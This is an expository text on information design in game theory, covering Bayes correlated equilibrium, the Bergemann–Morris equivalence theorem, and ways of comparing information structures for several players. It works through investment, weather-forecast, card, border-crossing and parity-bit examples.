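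Expansion leaves many pairs of information structures unranked. Suppose that only firm 1 knows the state in one structure and only firm 2 knows it in another. Neither expands the other, because moving between them takes information away from one of the firms. Blackwell's order ranks the 80 per cent consultant above the 65 per cent source, but the consultant alone is not an expansion of the source alone, because the firm doesn't keep the weaker signal. Giving the firm the clerk's copy as well produces an expansion but tells the firm nothing new. Bergemann and Morris's broader order for several players, individual sufficiency, is unaffected by such useless additions.

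### Obedience with several players

With one firm, the government only had to consider recommendations. The same approach works with many players. Imagine a mediator who sees the state and everyone's signals, draws a list of actions using a decision rule σ(a|t, θ), and privately tells each player their own part of it. The rule satisfies obedience if

Σ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ) ≥ Σ uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ)

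for every player i, signal tᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ. Both sums run over what the player doesn't know: the state θ, the others' signals t₋ᵢ and the others' recommendations a₋ᵢ. The probabilities are the same on both sides, because a player learns the same thing from a recommendation whether or not they follow it.

Dividing both sides of the inequality by the total probability of tᵢ and aᵢ would turn the weights into posterior beliefs. Without the division, the inequality is linear in σ, and it holds as 0 ≥ 0 for a recommendation that never occurs.

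A *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, or BCE, is a decision rule that satisfies obedience for every player. The players in Morris and Ui's matching game could not carry out the coin-toss rule by themselves, but it is a BCE because a player who obeys gets 1 for certain and a player who disobeys gets 0.

### The equivalence theorem

Bergemann and Morris's main theorem is that a decision rule σ is a BCE of (G, S) if and only if some expansion S* of S has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that produces σ. If βⱼ is player j's strategy in the expanded game, "produces" means that

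σ(a|t, θ) = Σ λ(t̃|t, θ) β₁(a₁|t₁, t̃₁) × … × βₙ(aₙ|tₙ, t̃ₙ),

where the sum runs over all lists of extra signals. The theorem has a short proof in each direction.

To construct an expansion from a BCE σ, let each player's extra signal be a recommended action, and set λ = σ. If everyone else follows their recommendations, the obedience inequality implies that following aᵢ is a best response for a player who has seen tᵢ and aᵢ. It is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium of the expanded game for all players to follow their recommendations, and this equilibrium produces σ.

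*From an expansion to a BCE.* Start with any expansion and any Bayes Nash equilibrium of it. Write D for what player i gains by choosing aᵢ instead of a′ᵢ when the others choose a₋ᵢ in state θ. Suppose that player i sometimes chooses aᵢ after seeing tᵢ and t̃ᵢ. Since this is an equilibrium, aᵢ must be a best response, so

Σ D ψ(θ) π(t|θ) λ(t̃|t, θ) β₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|t₋ᵢ, t̃₋ᵢ) ≥ 0,

where β₋ᵢ is the product of the other players' strategies and the sum runs over everything that player i doesn't know. Multiply this by βᵢ(aᵢ|tᵢ, t̃ᵢ), the probability that player i chooses aᵢ, and add up the results for all t̃ᵢ. By the formula for σ, the total is Σ D σ(a|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ) ≥ 0, which is the obedience inequality. This is the same pooling of signals that let the government consider only recommendations when there was one firm.

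A game has infinitely many expansions, each of which may have several equilibria, so they can't be checked one by one. The theorem makes it possible to search the set of BCE instead. With two players, two actions each, two states and no initial information, a BCE consists of eight probabilities that satisfy four obedience inequalities. Because these inequalities are linear, a mixture of two BCE is also a BCE, and a linear program can find the highest or lowest average of any quantity that depends on the outcome. Koh shows that the conditions are no longer linear in markets that firms enter and leave over time, where recommendations also affect future payoffs.

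The theorem also shows how the analyst's knowledge of the players' information narrows the predictions. If S* expands S, every expansion of S* is also an expansion of S, so every BCE outcome under S* is also a BCE outcome under S. In Blackwell's theorem, better information lets a decision maker produce more outcomes. But the BCE set already allows for any further information, so giving players more at the start only restricts what they can be induced to do.

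### Aumann's correlated equilibrium and Forges's five versions

When there is only one possible state, a BCE is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Players then learn nothing about payoffs from their signals, but can still use them to coordinate. For example, two drivers meet at a junction. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. Each driver is told only their own part of the plan. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding is worth 4 on average and going is worth 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going is worth 7 and yielding is worth 6. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average, for a total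 of 10. Without signals, the highest average total in equilibrium is 28/3, or about 9.33. In that equilibrium, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3, so they sometimes collide.

Aumann showed that correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise when players see extra signals unrelated to payoffs. Bergemann and Morris's theorem extends this result to games with an uncertain state. Others had already extended correlated equilibrium to such games in a different way, including Françoise Forges in her 1993 paper "Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information". Bergemann and Morris explain in their survey that the mediator in all five definitions has no information of its own and can only rearrange what the players know.

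The five definitions differ in what information the mediator can use and reveal. The Bayesian solution is the most permissive and lets the mediator see all the players' signals. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator has to ask players for their signals, so they must also be willing to report truthfully. In a strategic form correlated equilibrium, the mediator cannot ask, so it gives each player a plan with an action for every signal. The other two definitions restrict what a recommendation can reveal about the other players' signals.

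A BCE is more permissive than all of these because recommendations can also depend on the state. In the matching game, where the players know nothing about the state, any Bayesian solution gives each player an expected payoff of one half, while the BCE above gives each player 1. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, concede that it seems contrived to start a definition with a mediator who knows what no player knows. They defend this assumption with the theorem, which shows that the set would otherwise leave out outcomes that some information structure can produce.

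### A firm with its own information

In the investment game, investing yields 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. Suppose the firm has a private signal that is correct with probability q in either state. The government can give the firm further information, which may depend on that signal.

Let p_Bg be the probability that the firm invests in the bad state after a good signal, and define p_Bb, p_Gg and p_Gb in the same way. The firm obeys a recommendation to invest if

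The inequality (1 − q) p_Bg ≤ 0.55 q p_Gg holds after a good signal, and q p_Bb ≤ 0.55 (1 − q) p_Gb holds after a bad one.

To maximize investment, the government always recommends it in the good state, so p_Gg = p_Gb = 1. In the bad state, the total probability of investment is (1 − q) p_Bg + q p_Bb. The obedience conditions limit the two terms to 0.55q and 0.55(1 − q), which add up to 0.55 for any q. But the first term also can't exceed 1 − q, because p_Bg is a probability. This limit is tighter than 0.55q when q is above 1/1.55, or about 0.645, and the maximum is then (1 − q) + 0.55(1 − q) = 1.55(1 − q).

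At q = 0.6 the maximum is therefore still 0.55, and at q = 0.8 it is 0.31. The table also gives the total probability of investment over both states, including the lowest value that further information could bring about:

| Accuracy q | Highest in the bad state | Total, own signal only | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |
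| 0.7 | 0.465 | 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.733 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A signal with an accuracy of 0.6 doesn't constrain the government because the firm would ignore it. Even after a good signal, the firm believes the state is good with probability only 0.6, below the 0.645 at which investing becomes worthwhile. If the accuracy is 0.8, the firm invests after a good signal on its own, so the government tells it nothing more, since further information could only discourage it. After a bad signal, the government always recommends investment in the good state and recommends it with probability 0.1375 in the bad state. The firm's expected payoff is 0.12, the same as it would earn from its own signal alone.

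Bayes plausibility also limits how often a government could prevent investment. At q = 0.8, a firm with a good signal stays out only if it receives bad enough further news, and it can receive such news only so often. An analyst who knows only that the firm's information is at least as informative as the q = 0.8 signal can conclude that the firm invests between 21.8 and 65.5 per cent of the time.

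### Two firms, and the choice between public and private signals

Suppose now that two firms have no information of their own, and that each gets an additional payoff ε if both invest. If ε is positive, the firms' investments are *strategic complements*, meaning each firm has more reason to invest if the other does. If ε is negative, they are *strategic substitutes*. The government wants to maximise the sum of the two firms' probabilities of investing.

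For small ε, the government still recommends investment to both firms in the good state. Let p be the probability that a given firm invests in the bad state, and r the probability that both do. Obedience then requires

p ≤ 0.55 + (1 + r) ε.

With complements, a larger r loosens this condition, so the government should make the firms invest together by setting r = p. This gives p = (0.55 + ε)/(1 − ε), or 0.722 when ε = 0.1. A public announcement can coordinate the firms this way because both hear the same thing. If the government made them invest together as rarely as possible in the bad state, p would be only 0.6875.

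With substitutes, the government should keep r small. When ε = −0.1, it can set r = 0 and p = 0.45. In the bad state it tells only firm 1 to invest with probability 0.45, only firm 2 with probability 0.45, and neither with probability 0.1. These recommendations have to be private: a firm told to invest must not find out whether the other was told the same, since that would reveal the state. The best public announcement achieves only 0.409. For negative ε closer to zero than −0.05, p exceeds one half, and the firms must sometimes invest together in the bad state. (Bergemann and Morris state this condition the wrong way round in their survey.)

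In these examples the government doesn't care whether the firms act together, and correlation matters only because it affects obedience. A government that wants at least one firm to invest has a direct reason to give them different recommendations. In the bad state, it can toss a coin to decide which firm to tell to invest. If ε is at least −0.05, at least one firm then always invests, even though neither firm would invest in the bad state more than 55 per cent of the time if ε were zero.

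Withholding information can even benefit the players. Suppose each firm also gains a lot whenever the other invests. This doesn't change either firm's best choice, because neither controls the other's investment, but it makes more investment better for both. A government that cares only about the firms' total payoff will then hide some of the bad news, whereas it would disclose everything to a single decision maker whose aims it shared.

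In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) studied the choice between public and private messages in a laboratory. Public messages were more persuasive with complements, as the theory predicts. With substitutes, private messages should have been more persuasive, but public ones did just as well. The senders noticed and used public messages more often, especially with complements. Private messages have their theoretical advantage only if each receiver works out what the other has probably heard, so this advantage may be harder to obtain in practice than that of public messages.

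### Quadratic payoffs and normal uncertainty

Their 2013 paper applies BCE to a model that economists use for competing producers, investors who try to guess what others will do, and people influenced by their peers. There is a continuum of players, each too small to affect the average action A. The state θ has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d. Payoffs are quadratic, so each player's best action is linear in what that player expects:

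aᵢ = r Eᵢ[A] + s Eᵢ[θ] + k.

Here r, which is less than 1, measures how strongly a player responds to the others' actions, s measures the response to the state, and k is a constant. Actions are complements if r is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

Bergemann and Morris consider equilibria in which all players are alike and actions and the state are jointly normal. Information has no effect on the average action. Taking expectations on both sides of the equation gives E[a] = r E[a] + s m + k, so the mean is (k + s m)/(1 − r) in every BCE. What information can change is how much actions vary and what they vary with. Let ρ be the correlation between a player's action and the state, and c the correlation between two players' actions. Obedience fixes the standard deviation of each action at

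s ρ d ÷ (1 − r c).

The correlations can take any values for which ρ² ≤ c ≤ 1 and ρ is zero or has the same sign as s. The lower limit on c arises because the players all respond to the same state, which correlates their actions. Every such pair with ρ ≠ 0 arises in a Bayes Nash equilibrium where each player sees one private and one public signal, each equal to the state plus normal noise. Two noisy signals can therefore reproduce the effects of any symmetric normal information.

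This result changed the answer to the question of whether competing firms would share what they know about demand. In 1983 Richard Clarke found that firms choosing how much to produce would never agree to do so. He and later researchers assumed that a trade association would give every firm the same report of the pooled information. Bergemann and Morris allow it to send each firm a different noisy report. A firm profits from matching its output to demand, but loses when its rivals' output rises too. If total output has a strong enough effect on the price (r below −1), joint profits are highest when c = −1/r and ρ² = c.

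With r = −4, for example, the ideal correlation is 1/4 between two firms' outputs and 1/2 between output and demand. The part of profit that depends on information is then 56 per cent higher than if every firm knew demand exactly. If the firms' own signals already have a correlation of 1/4 or more, they do best to share nothing, as Clarke found. If r is −1 or higher, they do best to share everything.

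The paper also examines an analyst who knows the minimum precision of the players' private and public signals. As that minimum rises, the set of BCE shrinks and the lowest possible values of both correlations rise. Without a known minimum, even perfect data on actions and the state may not reveal whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes. Actions that follow the state closely could come from players who care a great deal about it or from players who are very well informed.

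### What if some information is impossible?

The theorem allows every rule λ, including some that are hard to imagine in practice. At q = 0.8, the government achieves a total investment probability of 0.655 only because its advice depends on the firm's own signal. If the government can't see that signal and asks the firm to report it, a firm with a good signal would pretend to have a bad one, because only firms with bad signals get useful advice. Lying would raise its expected payoff from 0.24 to 0.41.

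Without access to the firm's signal, the government can achieve at most 0.59, using a test with two results. The firm invests after the better result regardless of its own signal, and after the worse result only if its signal was good. Bergemann and Morris prove that, with one player, two actions and two states, a government that asks for the signal can do no better than one that doesn't. This need not hold with a third action, a third state or a second player.

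The figure of 0.59 is also the upper limit for an analyst who is sure that any extra information comes from a source whose errors are unrelated to the firm's. An analyst who can't rule out leaks, copies and audits needs the wider range. In either case, the BCE set shows which outcomes are possible but assigns no probabilities to the expansions that could produce them. Later work narrows the set by limiting how much players can know.

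### What if players choose a different equilibrium?

The theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium of the expanded game produces a given BCE. With one player, the choice of equilibrium is only a matter of breaking ties, but with two it can determine whether the firms invest at all. When ε = 0.1, under the best public announcement, each firm that hears "invest" believes the state is good with probability 0.58. A firm that invests alone then loses 0.1 on average, and the additional payoff from joint investment only raises its expected payoff to zero. If each firm expects the other to stay out, neither ever invests.

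Bergemann and Morris give a more extreme example. Two firms each get 0.55 if both invest, whatever the state. A firm that invests alone gets −1, except that firm 1 gets 0.55 if the state is good. A firm that does not invest gets 0. The state is good with probability 1 per cent, and only firm 1 knows the state. A designer wants at least one firm to invest. If the designer can choose the equilibrium, the designer need not do anything, because both firms always investing is already an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium, however, firm 1 invests only in the good state and firm 2 never invests, so investment occurs 1 per cent of the time.

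The designer can improve on this with messages that work like Rubinstein's e-mails. Suppose the possible situations are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and situation 1 is the good state. Firm 1 can tell situation 1 apart from the rest, but can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Firm 2 can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The designer chooses the probabilities so that a firm unsure between two situations gives the lower-numbered one a probability of 65 per cent.

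In situation 1, firm 1 invests whatever firm 2 does. So when firm 2 can't tell situation 1 from situation 2, it believes firm 1 will invest with a probability of at least 65 per cent. Firm 2's expected payoff from investing is then at least 0.65 × 0.55 − 0.35, which is slightly above zero, so it invests. Firm 1 then has the same reason to invest when it can't tell situation 2 from situation 3, and so on. In every equilibrium, therefore, both firms invest in every numbered situation.

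The numbered situations have a total probability of about 2.2 per cent, and the rest of the time the firms know they are outside the chain. No other messages can guarantee more than about 2.2 per cent, which is the probability of the good state multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.55). The best public announcement guarantees about 1.55 per cent. A designer who can choose the equilibrium gets 100 per cent.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Nonatomic* games have so many players that no individual affects the total, as with drivers on a road network. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) proves that if such a game has a weakly concave potential, a designer can secure the total payoff of any BCE, to within any chosen margin, in every equilibrium. A potential is a single function that reflects every player's incentives. In one of the paper's examples without a weakly concave potential,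 the information that makes the best total payoff possible also allows less efficient equilibria.

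## Ordering information for several players, 2000–2016

Expansion ranks two information structures only if one contains the other's signals. Blackwell's order for a single decision maker ranks more pairs, because it compares experiments by their value in every decision problem. This approach does not extend directly to several players, because better information can leave all of them worse off.

### A forecast that stops a deal

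If it rains, one farmer harvests 100 and another harvests nothing, and if it stays dry, the reverse happens. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. A harvest of x is worth √x to either farmer, so both dislike risk. Before the season, each decides whether to sign a contract to split the total harvest equally, which binds them only if both sign. Both signing is an equilibrium, since a certain harvest of 50 is worth about 7.07 to each farmer, while keeping their own uncertain harvest is worth 5 on average.

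Suppose that a weather service publishes a perfect forecast before the farmers decide whether to sign. The farmer who is about to harvest 100 refuses, so the contract never takes effect. Each farmer therefore expects only 5 before the forecast comes out. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after an early example in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). An imperfect forecast can cause the same loss. If it is right 75 per cent of the time, the farmer it favours expects 7.5 from the gamble and refuses. At 70 per cent, that farmer expects only 7 and still signs, so the forecast does no harm.

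Risk aversion isn't essential either. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game from earlier work by Bassan and others. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, right or wrong, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. The expected payoffs in equilibrium depend on who has seen the card:

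| Who knows the colour | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Player 1 only | $2 | $2 |
| Player 2 only | $1 | $4 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

If neither player knows the colour, player 2 does best to contradict player 1, and each wins $6 half the time. If both know it, both name it and get $2 each. If only player 1 knows it, player 2 copies the guess, and player 1 gets $2, a dollar less on average than when neither knows. If player 1 could peek without player 2 suspecting it, player 2 would still contradict the guess, and player 1 would win $6 every time. Knowing the colour therefore hurts player 1 because player 2 is aware of it and responds.

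### What information adds and what it rules out

Bergemann and Morris trace this ambiguity to two effects. More information lets players base their actions on more things, so more outcomes become feasible. It also gives them more ways to deviate, so an outcome must satisfy more incentive constraints. After hearing the forecast, both farmers could still sign, but one of them no longer wants to.

Both effects also apply to a single decision maker, but the extra constraints do no harm there because they remove only outcomes that the decision maker likes less than some alternative. In a game, the constraints on one player can remove an outcome that everyone prefers. However, in *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) identified a class of games in which all players benefit from more information. In these games, the better-informed players face only one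 Pareto-efficient combination of payoffs, so they don't disagree about which one to aim for. Blackwell's decision problems are a special case.

Several orders on information structures have come out of this, and they differ in which of the two effects they count. One small example separates them. Recall the game in which two players each choose α or β, and each gets 1 for matching in one state and 1 for failing to match in the other. The states are equally likely. Give each player a private bit, 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

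| Bits of players 1 and 2 | If the state rewards matching | If it rewards mismatching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Like the whispered recommendations in that game, the bits reveal the state only when combined. In *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024) pair the matching game with this structure, in which the state is the parity of the sum of the bits. If both players choose α after a 0 and β after a 1, each gets 1 for certain. Under the null information structure, each gets 1/2 on average whatever they do. The parity structure expands the null structure, as any information structure does, but the null structure doesn't expand the parity structure, because it leaves out the bits.

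### Gossner's faithful reproduction

Olivier Gossner's order accounts for both effects. Gossner (1996), in *Comparison of information structures*, calls one structure *richer* than another if, in every game, it allows every equilibrium outcome that the other allows. As Gossner notes in the abstract of the published version, *Comparison of Information Structures* (2000), the richer structure can therefore make all the players at least as well off as the other does.

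Gossner's main result is that a structure I is richer than J exactly when the players can *faithfully reproduce* J from I. Each player must be able to turn their signal from I into a new signal by privately adding noise, so that the new signals and the state have the same joint distribution as in J. Brooks and colleagues call this an *individual garbling*. Given the new signal, the old one must also give the player no further information about the state or the other players' new signals. Otherwise the player would be tempted to use it.

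The players can faithfully reproduce the null structure from the parity bits by ignoring them. If one player ignores their bit, the other's bit is useless, so neither has a reason to use their own. Ignoring the weather forecast is not faithful, because the favoured farmer gains by using it.

Brooks and colleagues give a less obvious failure. Suppose player 1 receives a faulty copy of the bit, in which a 0 turns into a 1 a quarter of the time. Acting on the signals is still an equilibrium of the matching game, and each player now gets 7/8. With accurate bits, player 1 could imitate this by adding the same errors on purpose. But a player 1 who has seen a 0 gets nothing by choosing β when player 2 follows the bits, so will not do this. No equilibrium under the accurate bits produces the same joint distribution of actions and states. The accurate structure is therefore not richer than the faulty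 one, although it allows a higher payoff.

One direction of Gossner's proof is simple, because players who can faithfully reproduce J can do so and then play whatever equilibrium they would have played with J. For the other direction, he constructs a game in which players report both their signals and their beliefs about the others' signals. A player's payoff includes the logarithm of the probability they gave to what the others reported, which rewards reporting beliefs honestly. The logarithm is minus infinity if that probability was zero, so Gossner needs an extra step to approximate the game by ones with bounded payoffs. Brooks and colleagues later proved the same equivalence using only finite games.

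This order does not rank structures by how much the players know. With a single player, one structure can faithfully reproduce another only when both produce the same distribution of posteriors. A strictly better experiment is never richer, because in some decision problem the better-informed person would no longer take an action that was optimal before. With several players, a richer structure can offer more ways to coordinate, but the players' beliefs about the state, and about one another's beliefs, must be distributed exactly as before.

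### Opposed interests and shared interests

For a ranking that rewards knowledge, one can restrict attention to games in which information has a clear effect. Zero-sum games are one such class. Suppose that a smuggler and a guard each choose one of two border crossings. Only one crossing has a working scanner, and each is equally likely to be the one. The guard catches the smuggler only if both go to the crossing where the scanner works. The probability of a catch in equilibrium is as follows:

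| Who knows where the scanner works | Probability of a catch |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 |
| Guard only | 1/2 |
| Smuggler only | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

The guard gains from information and loses when the smuggler has it. This holds in every zero-sum game, because a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most that the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. A player with an extra signal could ignore it and use the old strategy, which would guarantee the same payoff even if the opponent knew about the signal. Player 1 had no such guarantee in the card game. A public announcement informs both sides, so it can help either of them, and here it lowers the guard's chances from 1/4 to 0.

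Gossner and Jean-François Mertens asked in 2001 how to compare structures that differ in both players' information. Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, solved the problem with a condition based on Blackwell's garblings. In the border example, a structure S is at least as good for the guard as S′ in every finite zero-sum game exactly when adding noise to the guard's signal in S can give the same structure as adding noise to the smuggler's signal in S′.

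This condition is sufficient for the guard to do at least as well under S as under S′. Adding noise to the guard's signal in S cannot help the guard. By assumption, it gives the same structure as adding noise to the smuggler's signal in S′, which cannot hurt the guard. The converse is harder to prove. Peski did so for finitely many states and signals, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended the theorem to a broad class of infinite state and signal spaces. If the two players' signals are independent given the state, the condition holds exactly when the guard's signal is at least as informative in S as in S′, in Blackwell's sense, and the smuggler's is no more informative.

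By Peski's condition, the parity bits are worthless in every zero-sum game. They are informative only if both players use them, and in a zero-sum game one player always prefers not to. If the guard discards their bit, the smuggler is in the same position as if they had no information and tossed a coin. The same argument works with the roles reversed, so neither side prefers the bits to the null structure.

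Games in which all players have the same payoff are at the other extreme. A list of strategies that gives the highest shared payoff available is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by departing from it. The best equilibrium therefore depends only on which outcomes are feasible. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, call one structure better than another if its highest equilibrium payoff is at least as high in every such game. They characterise this order by random maps from signals of the better structure to signals of the other. They do so for Nash equilibrium and for three kinds of equilibrium that allow the players more help from a mediator.

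For Nash equilibrium, each player must be able to translate their own signal without knowing the others'. The players may use a random draw that they all see, but it cannot raise the highest payoff, because some result of the draw is at least as good as the average. By this standard, the parity bits are strictly better than nothing, because uninformed players can't generate bits whose parity depends on the state. The parity bits raise the payoff in the matching game from 1/2 to 1.

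In 2013 the same authors asked, in *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence*, when two structures lead to the same equilibrium outcomes in every game. For Nash equilibrium the answer is that each must be an individual garbling of the other. According to Brooks and colleagues, one can check this by merging signals. Whenever two signals give a player the same belief about the state and the other players' signals, treat them as one. The two structures are equivalent if they are identical after all such mergers, apart from the names of the signals. In the parity structure nothing merges. A player with a 0 thinks that the other's bit is 0 if the state rewards matching, and a player with a 1 thinks that it is 1. (More recent work, such as Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, compares sources that inform all players publicly.)

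### Individual sufficiency

Bergemann and Morris isolate the effect of information on incentives by comparing the sets of Bayes correlated equilibria (BCE) that structures allow. Better initial information can shrink a structure's BCE set but never enlarge it. Ranking structures by this effect gives the same order as *individual sufficiency*.

Take two structures S and S′, with signals t and t′. S is individually sufficient for S′ if they have a combination in which

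Pr(t′ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = Pr(t′ᵢ | tᵢ) for every player i.

Given player i's signal tᵢ in S, the state and the other players' signals in S don't help predict player i's signal t′ᵢ in S′. Conditional independence is symmetric, so a player who already has tᵢ would learn nothing from t′ᵢ about the state or the others' signals in S. With one player, this is Blackwell's garbling condition.

The definition applies to each player separately, so the noise that turns tᵢ into t′ᵢ may be correlated across players, even in a way that depends on the state, as long as no single player's noise does. This makes the condition weaker than individual garbling, where the players add their noise independently, and easier to check. The equations for individual sufficiency are linear in the probabilities of the combination and of each player's noise, so a linear program can find a suitable combination or show that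 none exists. Requiring independent noise would introduce products of unknown probabilities.

The parity bits are an extreme example of this correlation. The null structure and the parity structure are individually sufficient for each other. The null structure is individually sufficient for the parity structure because, if we combine them by giving uninformed players the bits, each player's bit is 0 with probability 1/2 regardless of the state, which is all that the definition requires. The parity structure is individually sufficient for the null structure because a signal with only one possible value is trivial to predict.

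Two other comparisons give an idea of what the order measures:

- Expansion can't rank a structure in which only firm 1 knows the state against one in which only firm 2 does, and neither can individual sufficiency. The firms have the same knowledge between them in both cases, but an uninformed firm can't simulate knowing the state.
- Suppose that two firms each have a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. In one structure they read the same report, and in the other they read separate reports with independent errors. Each firm knows equally much about the state in both, yet the order doesn't rank them. The only way to turn one 80 per cent signal into another is to leave it alone (up to relabeling), and that can't make identical reports independent or independent reports identical.

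As Bergemann and Morris note, individual sufficiency neither implies nor follows from the condition that the players' pooled signals in S are sufficient for their pooled signals in S′. In the example of the two firms that take turns knowing the state, the pooled signals are sufficient but individual sufficiency fails. The null structure is individually sufficient for the parity structure, although its pooled signals are not sufficient for the pooled parity signals.

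### Why it matches the BCE sets

Bergemann and Morris prove that S is individually sufficient for S′ if and only if, in every basic game, each BCE outcome under S is also a BCE outcome under S′. The theorem requires the comparison to hold in all games because an improvement in information may not show up in a single game, as in the investment game when the firm's signal was too weak to act on.

First suppose that S is individually sufficient for S′, and take a BCE σ under S. We need a decision rule with the same outcome that players with signals from S′ will obey. Let the mediator see t′ and θ, draw a list t from its conditional distribution in the combination, and then recommend actions using σ. In symbols,

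σ′(a|t′, θ) = Σ σ(a|t, θ) Pr(t|t′, θ),

where the sum runs over t. This gives the right outcome because averaging over t′ restores the original distribution of t in each state. For obedience, write D for what player i gains by choosing the recommended action aᵢ instead of some alternative, given the state and the others' actions. The sum that has to be non-negative for a player with signal t′ᵢ works out as

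Σ Pr(t′ᵢ|tᵢ) × [Σ D σ(a|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ)],

where the outer sum runs over tᵢ and the inner one over θ, t₋ᵢ and a₋ᵢ. Individual sufficiency is what lets us take Pr(t′ᵢ|tᵢ) outside the inner sum. Each expression in square brackets is non-negative because players obey σ under S, so the whole is non-negative too. In other words, the player would obey if they knew tᵢ, whatever tᵢ was, and so they also obey without knowing it.

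For the converse, one can use a scoring rule, as Gossner did. Each player names either one of their possible signals in S or a belief, chosen from a long list, about the state and the signals that the others name. The player is scored on the accuracy of the belief they named, or of the belief that goes with the signal they named. If that belief gives probability p(x) to the outcome x that occurs, the score is 2p(x) minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the belief. The expected score is always finite and is highest when the player reports their true belief.

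Under S, it is an equilibrium for players to name their true signals, and the outcome is the joint distribution of t and θ. If every BCE outcome under S is also one under S′, a mediator can get players with signals from S′ to name signals that have this same joint distribution with the state. The recommended signals t and the players' actual signals t′ form a combination of S and S′. If t′ᵢ added much information about the state or t₋ᵢ beyond what tᵢ provides, a player told to name tᵢ would score better with another belief on the list and would disobey. So t′ᵢ can add very little to tᵢ. Making the list of beliefs ever finer and taking the limit gives a combination in which t′ᵢ adds nothing, which is individual sufficiency.

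In the matching game, the theorem implies that the null and parity structures have the same BCE set. To check this directly, take any BCE outcome under the null structure and suppose that the players receive the bits. The mediator can ignore the bits and draw recommendations based on the state alone. Each player's bit is then unrelated to the state and to all the recommendations, so it gives the player no reason to disobey. The opposite inclusion holds because taking away the bits removes obedience constraints. Under either structure, each player's expected payoff in a BCE can be anything from 1/2 to 1. It can't be lower because a player who tosses a coin gets 1/2 whatever the other does. The Nash equilibria differ, however, because without a mediator who knows the state, the players need the bits to get a payoff of 1.

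### Expansions and redundant signals

If S is an expansion of S′, it is individually sufficient for S′, because each player still has the original signal and can predict it perfectly. The converse holds only up to *redundant signals*, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir's term for signals that differ without changing a player's beliefs about the state or about others' beliefs. Suppose that S is individually sufficient for S′, and that each player sees their signals from both structures, drawn from the combination that establishes this sufficiency. This larger structure expands S′. But t′ᵢ doesn't change the beliefs of a player who already has tᵢ, either about the state or about anyone else's beliefs. The larger structure therefore gives the players the same beliefs as S at every level, so S matches an expansion of S′ apart from redundant signals.

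This explains the puzzle of the parity bits. Together the bits reveal the state, but whatever they are, each player believes that the state is fifty-fifty, that the other player believes the same, and so on. Bergemann and Morris state the general rule that two structures are individually sufficient for each other if and only if they lead to the same beliefs and higher-order beliefs about the state. Gossner's order therefore ranks one structure above another only when each is individually sufficient for the other. If the players can faithfully reproduce J from I, then structure I can be richer than J only because of its redundant signals.

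The same example shows that a claim in Bergemann and Morris's survey is false for Nash equilibrium. They write that in games with common interests, more information in the sense of individual sufficiency means more attainable outcomes. The null structure is individually sufficient for the parity structure, but in the matching game, where the players' payoffs are always equal, the null structure attains only 1/2 and the parity structure attains 1. The claim is true if a mediator may correlate the players' actions with one another and with the state without telling any of them more than they already know.

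How much this matters depends on how the order is used. Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, study what data on firms' choices can reveal about their information. They treat structures that lead to the same beliefs as identical, which makes expansion and individual sufficiency the same order. They argue that such structures lead to the same actions, so no data can tell them apart. This is true of BCE predictions, but not always of equilibrium play. In the earlier example of two drivers and a mediator, an observer who saw both drivers yield a third of the time, and never saw them collide, could infer that they had some signal in common. Without signals, both drivers can yield only in an equilibrium where they sometimes collide, so the observer would eventually see collisions even if the drivers played different equilibria on different days.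 Yet the drivers' signals are entirely redundant, because there is only one possible state.

A slight change to the parity structure can also remove redundancy. Suppose that in the state that rewards matching, both bits are 0 with probability 0.51 and both are 1 with probability 0.49. The bits are no longer redundant, because a player with a 0 now believes that this state has probability 0.505, and a player with a 1 believes that it has probability 0.495. Acting on the bits still gives a payoff of 1 for certain. If we move 0.51 and 0.49 towards 0.5, the payoff stays at 1. But if we discard redundant signals, it drops to 1/2 when both probabilities reach 0.5.

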